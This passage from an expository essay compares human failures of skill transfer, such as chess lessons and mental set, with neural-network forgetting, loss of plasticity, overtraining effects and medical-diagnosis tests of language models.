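| Sala and Gobet (2020) | music | about 0.2 in the weaker studies | about 0 |
| Sala and colleagues (2019) | working memory, video games, music, chess and others | small or none | 0 |

An active control group does some other new activity, such as learning draughts, instead of continuing ordinary lessons. This matters because children may try harder, and teachers may expect more of them, when an activity is new. The doubt about the early chess studies proved justified. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a trial with about 4,000 children in 100 English primary schools. They found that a year after the chess lessons ended, the children who had taken them were no better at mathematics than the others.

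The 2019 analysis combined earlier meta-analyses and found that working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. But after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the estimated far transfer was zero for every type of training and every age group. They called this lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". Gobet's theory of chess skill would predict this result, because being able to recognise thousands of groups of chess pieces is of no use outside chess.

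Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann disagree with the conclusion about music. They reanalysed the studies in 2022 and found a small benefit. Studies of people who had learned to program show a larger one. Ronny Scherer and colleagues combined 105 of these studies in 2019 and estimated an effect size of 0.47 for far transfer, mainly to creative thinking, mathematics and the monitoring of one's own thinking. The effects were smaller in studies with active control groups, and programming has more in common with mathematics than chess has, so some of this may not be far transfer.

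Schooling is the most serious challenge to the claim that lack of transfer is an invariant. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises intelligence test scores by about 1 to 5 points. Some of the data came from changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer, so cleverer people choosing more education can't fully explain the result. Earlier work by Ritchie and others suggests that school improves a range of specific skills that the tests measure, rather than one general ability. But a person who acquires enough specific skills can solve more kinds of problem, even if no single ability underlies them.

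Training can also carry over when it teaches a rule that applies to many subjects. In the 1980s Richard Nisbett and colleagues found that short lessons on the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday matters such as sport and first impressions. Two years of postgraduate study in psychology greatly improved statistical reasoning, while two years of chemistry did not. Such a rule is explicit and useful in many fields, but like DENDRAL's specialised methods, it is powerful because it covers only some problems, in this case those that involve chance or samples.

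In 2014, André Tricot and Sweller gave a different explanation for the failures. They argue that people have evolved to pick up the most general methods without instruction, so teaching those methods adds almost nothing. A toddler who pushes a chair to a shelf to reach a toy is already using means-ends analysis. If they are right, the failure to teach general problem solving is not evidence that it can't be written down, and people have already written down at least means-ends analysis, in GPS. The explanation fits less well with Schoenfeld's students, who had to be asked repeatedly what they were doing before they began to ask themselves.

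## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn or transfer

Practice can make people overlook a better method, but they can usually still learn it once someone points it out. Neural networks, by contrast, can lose some of their ability to learn. This matters for the claim that people can write a learner even if they cannot write general problem-solving ability directly, because a learner that lost its ability to learn would stop acquiring new kinds of competence.

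Four effects are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own comparison.

| Effect | What happens | What a researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| forgetting | learning new tasks erases old ones | performance at the old task before and after the new training |
| loss of plasticity | after long training, the network learns new material less well | how well it learns the same new task after short and long training |
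| negative transfer | learning one task hurts another | performance at the other task with and without that learning |
| mental set | the solver answers an altered problem as if it were the familiar one | answers to the familiar and the altered version |

Forgetting is the oldest of these findings. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, and then to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it soon got the old ones wrong. Both sets of sums relied on the same weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and training on the new sums changed those weights without preserving the old answers. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.

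Loss of plasticity is a different problem. A network whose weights could no longer change would forget nothing, but it would also learn nothing.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in neural networks around 2000. The best-known demonstration with modern methods is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Richard Sutton and colleagues. They needed many equally difficult tasks, so that a fall in performance could not be due to harder problems. They took 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, which can form about half a million pairs, and each task was to tell the two classes in a pair apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 600 pictures of each class, was tested on 100 others of each, and moved on to the next pair with most of its weights intact.

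The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better, and in some cases worse, than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels. Changing the size of the weight adjustments affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

In another experiment, the number of classes grew from 5 to 100 in steps of five. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this result, because the network kept training on all the old classes.

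A simulated ant-like robot lost plasticity even though its task never changed. It improved at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines what it experiences, so its training data change even when the world does not.

During training, many neurons in these networks went dormant, hardly responding to any input, and others came to duplicate one another. Neurons in a new network respond to different things because their weights are random. Ordinary training gradually reduces this variety.

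Dohare and colleagues restored the variety with a small change to backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. Their version, continual backpropagation, adds four steps:

1. It keeps a running score of how useful each neuron is. The score multiplies the size of the neuron's output by the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections.
2. From time to time it picks the neuron with the lowest score in a layer.
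3. It gives this neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb the network's answers.
4. It protects the new neuron from replacement for a fixed number of steps, because with outgoing weights of zero it would otherwise count as useless at once.

In the experiment with growing numbers of classes, this method replaced about one of the 512 neurons in the last layer every 200 steps, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A penalty on large weights also kept networks learning through at least 5,000 pairs of pictures. But some popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse.

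The remedy is a short written procedure, so loss of plasticity is a fault of particular learning algorithms and does not show that nobody can write a program that keeps learning. But these networks were small, and the group considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained small language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights), not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each model learned to predict text in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then returned to English with new text. One cycle through the languages took 40 billion tokens, and the experiment ran for up to 48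 cycles.

At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. They chose Vietnamese because it was never part of the main training and is unrelated to the languages that were. As the copy trained, they regularly measured its error on Vietnamese text it had not seen and calculated the area under the resulting curve. If two copies reach the same final error, the one that gets there sooner has the smaller area.

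In the larger models, the early cycles helped with Vietnamese. The area shrank by 0.5% in the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5% in the one with 314 million. But the area eventually began to grow in every model. The growth started right after the first cycle in the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh in the model with 83 million.

To find the turning point more exactly, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested more often, smoothed each curve and took its lowest point. They then fitted a formula:

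T = 1.3 × 10^-5 × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size multiplies the training before the decline by only about 1.77. The table shows the formula's results, and the last three are for model sizes outside the range tested.

| Parameters | Blocks before the decline | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
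|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 83 million | 46 | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | 12,000 | 60 trillion | 860 |

As the last column shows, larger models can train on more text before the decline begins, but on fewer tokens per parameter. A well-known recommendation from 2022 was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, far below every figure in the table. Developers have since gone well beyond that. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is more than the roughly 10 trillion at which the formula predicts the decline begins for a model of that size.

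The decline also occurred when the training data stayed the same. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and all three eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The model with 27 million parameters fell below its first test result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time. The first test came much earlier with the mixture, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The results still suggest that the decline does not require switching tasks.

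The cause is unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in one layer went dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Weight growth did not consistently match the decline either.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* how another common measure can mislead. It counts the independent patterns in a network's responses to its inputs, on the assumption that more variety makes learning easier. They constructed a network that scores almost as high as possible but responds identically to two particular inputs. If a new task requires opposite answers for those two, their training signals cancel out and the network learns nothing. A network with varied responses can therefore still lack the distinction a new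 problem requires.

The formula fits eight small language models, with some clear outliers, and applying it to a model with 70 billion parameters means extrapolating to more than 200 times the size of the largest. The measured changes were also small, and the researchers compared each model with its own earlier state instead of an untrained network, so a model past its turning point may still learn Vietnamese much faster than a new one. They also kept the size of weight adjustments constant after a warm-up, while developers of large models usually reduce it towards the end of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the loss of learning ability. Their measurements support the view that scale delays it, but estimating whether the delay could outlast any realistic amount of training still requires extrapolation.

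### When more training makes a model harder to change

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict a huge amount of general text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a purpose such as following instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked whether more pre-training always leads to a better fine-tuned model.

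Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with published copies from different stages of pre-training. Before fine-tuning, later copies were always better. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, matching a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining, although it was small.

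Experiments with much smaller models suggest why it happens. The researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of models at different stages of pre-training. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise increased its error. At first, the benefit of further training outweighed this growing sensitivity and the final error fell, but later the sensitivity outweighed the benefit and the error rose. Fine-tuning with weight adjustments of a fixed size had the same effect as noise. Smaller adjustments did less damage but could leave the model worse at the new task.

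A simplified mathematical model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose a task consists of separate patterns of different strengths, and a network learns the strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength s removes an error of s². But noise in the weights can then disturb that pattern too, which adds an expected error of at least c × s, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. If c is 2, learning a pattern of strength 5 removes an error of 25 and adds about 10. Learning a pattern of strength 1 removes 1 and adds about 2, which increases the expected error overall.

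The saved copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the weight adjustments gradually became smaller, so they differed in more than the amount of training text. The effect still appeared in experiments with small models that removed this difference. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens.

Both OLMo results roughly agree with the Vietnamese experiments, whose formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The damage from overtraining is only partly a loss of plasticity. Much of it is the loss of what the model had learned before fine-tuning, or forgetting. Only the poorer results on the new task show that the model had become worse at learning.

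### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Fine-tuning can also help or harm skills it was not meant to change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 models that were good at mathematics and that their developers had fine-tuned to reason. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as programming, science and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

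The Transferability Index is the average relative gain in one of the other groups divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. If mathematics scores rise by 50% and programming scores by 10%, the index for programming is 20. A negative index means the other skill got worse.

The fine-tuning method was the best predictor of transfer. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices, while supervised models often had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning.

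These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement. The table shows average percentage scores.

| Tasks | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
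|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index was −41 for the copy trained with supervised learning and +29 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on mathematics more than halved the model's scores on tasks that have little to do with mathematics.

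Supervised fine-tuning's apparent success on other reasoning depends almost entirely on one planning test, where the original model scored 10.7% and the copies trained with each method both scored over 65%. Without that test, the average rose from 36.6% before training to 37.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2% after reinforcement learning, so only the gains from reinforcement learning carried over broadly.

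Some of the harm may concern the form of the answers. The supervised copy scored 2.3% on a test of recognising invented statements. Guessing yes or no would normally get about half right, so the copy probably often failed to answer in the expected form. The original model was also weak at some of these tests, and reinforcement learning may have helped partly by making it give usable answers more often.

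The index can also be misleading. Another supervised copy, trained on solutions without long reasoning, averaged 29.0% on the tasks that need little reasoning. This was better than the other supervised copy, yet its index was −250. The index was so low because the copy had learned little mathematics, and dividing by a small gain magnifies any loss.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less harm because it changes the model less. This is plausible, since a model that learns from its own solutions mostly strengthens things it could already write. The reinforced copy's word choices stayed closer to the original model's, and many of its clearest changes were in logical words such as "but" and "so". Their measure of internal change explains less, because on tasks that need little reasoning it was 36.9 for the reinforced copy and 38.2 for the supervised one, a tiny difference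 compared with the gap between the two copies' scores.

Even so, mathematics training did more for this model than chess lessons did for schoolchildren. The model had probably already learned the components of the other skills in pre-training, so the experiment does not show that mathematics practice alone creates those skills.

### Familiar questions with altered facts

The tests so far measure whether earlier training makes new learning harder or damages other skills. Tests of mental set check whether a solver notices that a familiar problem has changed. In 2023 Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues gave language models puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort sixteen words into four groups and some words seem to fit more than one group. The models did much worse than people, but they did better when the researchers removed the misleading overlaps.

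More capable models do not always make fewer such errors. In 2023 Ian McKenzie and colleagues described tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task asked for a well-known saying with an unusual last word, and larger models more often gave the usual ending. Another asked whether it follows that John has no pet, given that he has no dog and that if he has a pet, it is a dog. It does follow, but larger models more often said it did not. Jason Wei and colleagues then found that on six of eleven such tasks, performance improved again in a still larger model. A decline over one range of model sizes therefore does not reliably predict how larger models will perform.

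Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested mental set in medical diagnosis. They started from a collection of artificial patient records covering 49 diseases and built pairs of cases in four steps:

1. They selected records in which the correct disease and its closest rival had almost the same estimated probability.
2. A language model turned each record into a description in the patient's own words.
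3. A language model replaced the details that pointed to the correct disease with details that pointed to the rival, and left the rest unchanged.
4. Three language models judged the altered case, and the researchers kept it if at least two agreed that it now indicated the rival disease.

This produced 5,383 pairs. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 of them and found 96.1% valid.

In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath and a family history of collapsed lungs. In the ordinary version, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is a collapsed lung. In the altered version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the likely cause is a clot that has travelled to the lung. A model with a mental set still diagnoses a collapsed lung.

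Chen and colleagues counted how often a model that got the ordinary case right gave the same diagnosis for the altered one. This rate ranged from 37% to 66% across the 15 language models they tested. What happened in the remaining cases can be calculated from their figures. The last three columns below are shares of the pairs whose ordinary case the model got right.

| Model | Ordinary case right | Altered case also right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
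|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models form stronger expectations and so are more likely to miss contrary evidence. The table gives this only weak support. Claude repeated the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 but made more errors of other kinds, so the two were right about the altered case equally often. Within the Qwen3 family, larger size did not solve the problem, but it did not reliably make it worse either, as the rate of repeated diagnoses fell from 54% in the smallest model tested to 43% in the largest.

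The researchers also used GPT-5 to sort the failures of three models by their written reasoning, and human experts checked only some of the results. In blindness, the reasoning omits the decisive detail. In underthinking, it includes the detail but not what follows from it. In overthinking, it includes a made-up explanation that makes the detail fit the wrong diagnosis. About 35% of GPT-5's own failures were blindness, 43% were underthinking and 22% were overthinking. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect account of its own addition showed, so a detail missing from the text may still have influenced the model.

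Chen and colleagues lowered the rate of repeated diagnoses from 43% to 38% with a more structured method. Their agent, built around Qwen3-32B, lists the patient's facts separately from the possible diagnoses, looks for evidence that would distinguish between those diagnoses, and checks whether anything that each diagnosis predicts is missing. Adding knowledge gathered from training cases lowered the rate to 34%, though some of that gain may come from familiarity with this collection of records.

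MedEinst did not test whether doctors make the same mistakes. In 2025 Jonathan Kim and colleagues gave doctors and language models a smaller set of medical questions designed to prompt a familiar but wrong answer, and the doctors did better. Both studies tested models older than the best current ones, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### Gradual change, resets and size

Most experiments on loss of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next, which may exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compared sudden and gradual changes. In one test, a small network memorised random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, and each new task replaced all the labels. With sudden changes, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

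In the gradual version, each label changed in small steps. If a picture's label was changing from 3 to 7, the training target moved from a 100% probability of 3 to an equal probability for every digit, and then to a 100% probability of 7. With 50 steps between tasks, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With only two steps, accuracy was higher than with a sudden change but still declined. For language tasks, Liu and Mou gradually changed the proportions of examples from the old and new tasks, which also preserved most of the network's ability to learn.

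In their explanation, training settles a network at a point where any small change to its weights would increase its error. If the task changes slightly, this point moves only slightly and the network can follow it, but a sudden change may leave the network far from any good solution and close to a poor one.

Much real change is gradual, as when a word slowly acquires a new meaning, so the most alarming results may not apply to it. But someone can introduce a new task gradually only if they already have examples of it, and a solver has no such examples before it meets an unforeseen kind of problem. The Vietnamese experiments are also evidence that gradual change does not fully prevent loss of plasticity, since models lost plasticity even when their training data did not change.

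Resetting dormant neurons worked well on image tasks but has less support in language. Liu and Mou tried a related method, ReDo, which helped moderately on image tasks but did worse on language tasks, possibly because neurons in transformers rarely become completely inactive, leaving few to reset. Liu and Mou did not test continual backpropagation, and their language model was a single layer of a small transformer.

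Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention stronger weight decay as another option. Weight decay pushes a network's weights to be small, which helped a network learn modular addition. Recent research suggests that stronger weight decay keeps language models more adaptable, although they do somewhat worse in pre-training.

Developers can also avoid the problem by not training a model indefinitely, and they usually freeze its weights before release and later train a new one. In the meantime the model can still adapt to what it reads, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. None of the plasticity experiments measures this kind of adaptation. They are evidence about whether one network can keep learning for years, which is a narrower question than whether it can solve an unfamiliar problem today.

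### How far the likeness to human experts goes

The resemblance to human failures is closest for mental set. A model that still diagnoses a collapsed lung after the decisive fact has changed behaves much like the people who failed Luchins's extinction problem. Both had just shown they could handle the familiar version. Some models also mention the contrary evidence and then explain it away, which resembles the chess players' one-sided search for alternatives.

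But the human experiments establish the cause more firmly, because they compared people with and without the practice or the familiar solution. MedEinst did not vary what the models had learned, or test whether they could recognise the clot in a patient without the misleading family history. Some of the models' failures may therefore come from weak medical knowledge instead of a fixed expectation.

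The comparison with human rigidity is much weaker for loss of plasticity. A mental set can form within minutes and weaken after a warning, whereas loss of plasticity takes a very long period of training and lies in the weights, so no instruction can remove it. Forgetting differs from both. The supervised copy of Qwen3-14B lost half of an unrelated skill, which does not normally happen to a chess master who learns to teach.

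Overtraining makes a model's knowledge fragile, which is the opposite of the entrenchment Erik Dane describes in experts, whose knowledge is hard to revise. A small change to an overtrained model's weights does more damage than the same change would have done earlier in training.

One human finding does resemble loss of plasticity. Adults recognise words they learned early in childhood faster than words they learned later, even when they use both equally often. In 2000 the psychologists Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph trained networks on one set of patterns and later added another, and the early patterns kept their advantage long after the addition. They proposed that early learning shapes a network while it is still easy to change, and that the same happens in people. But the effect in people is modest, and adults keep learning new words throughout their lives.
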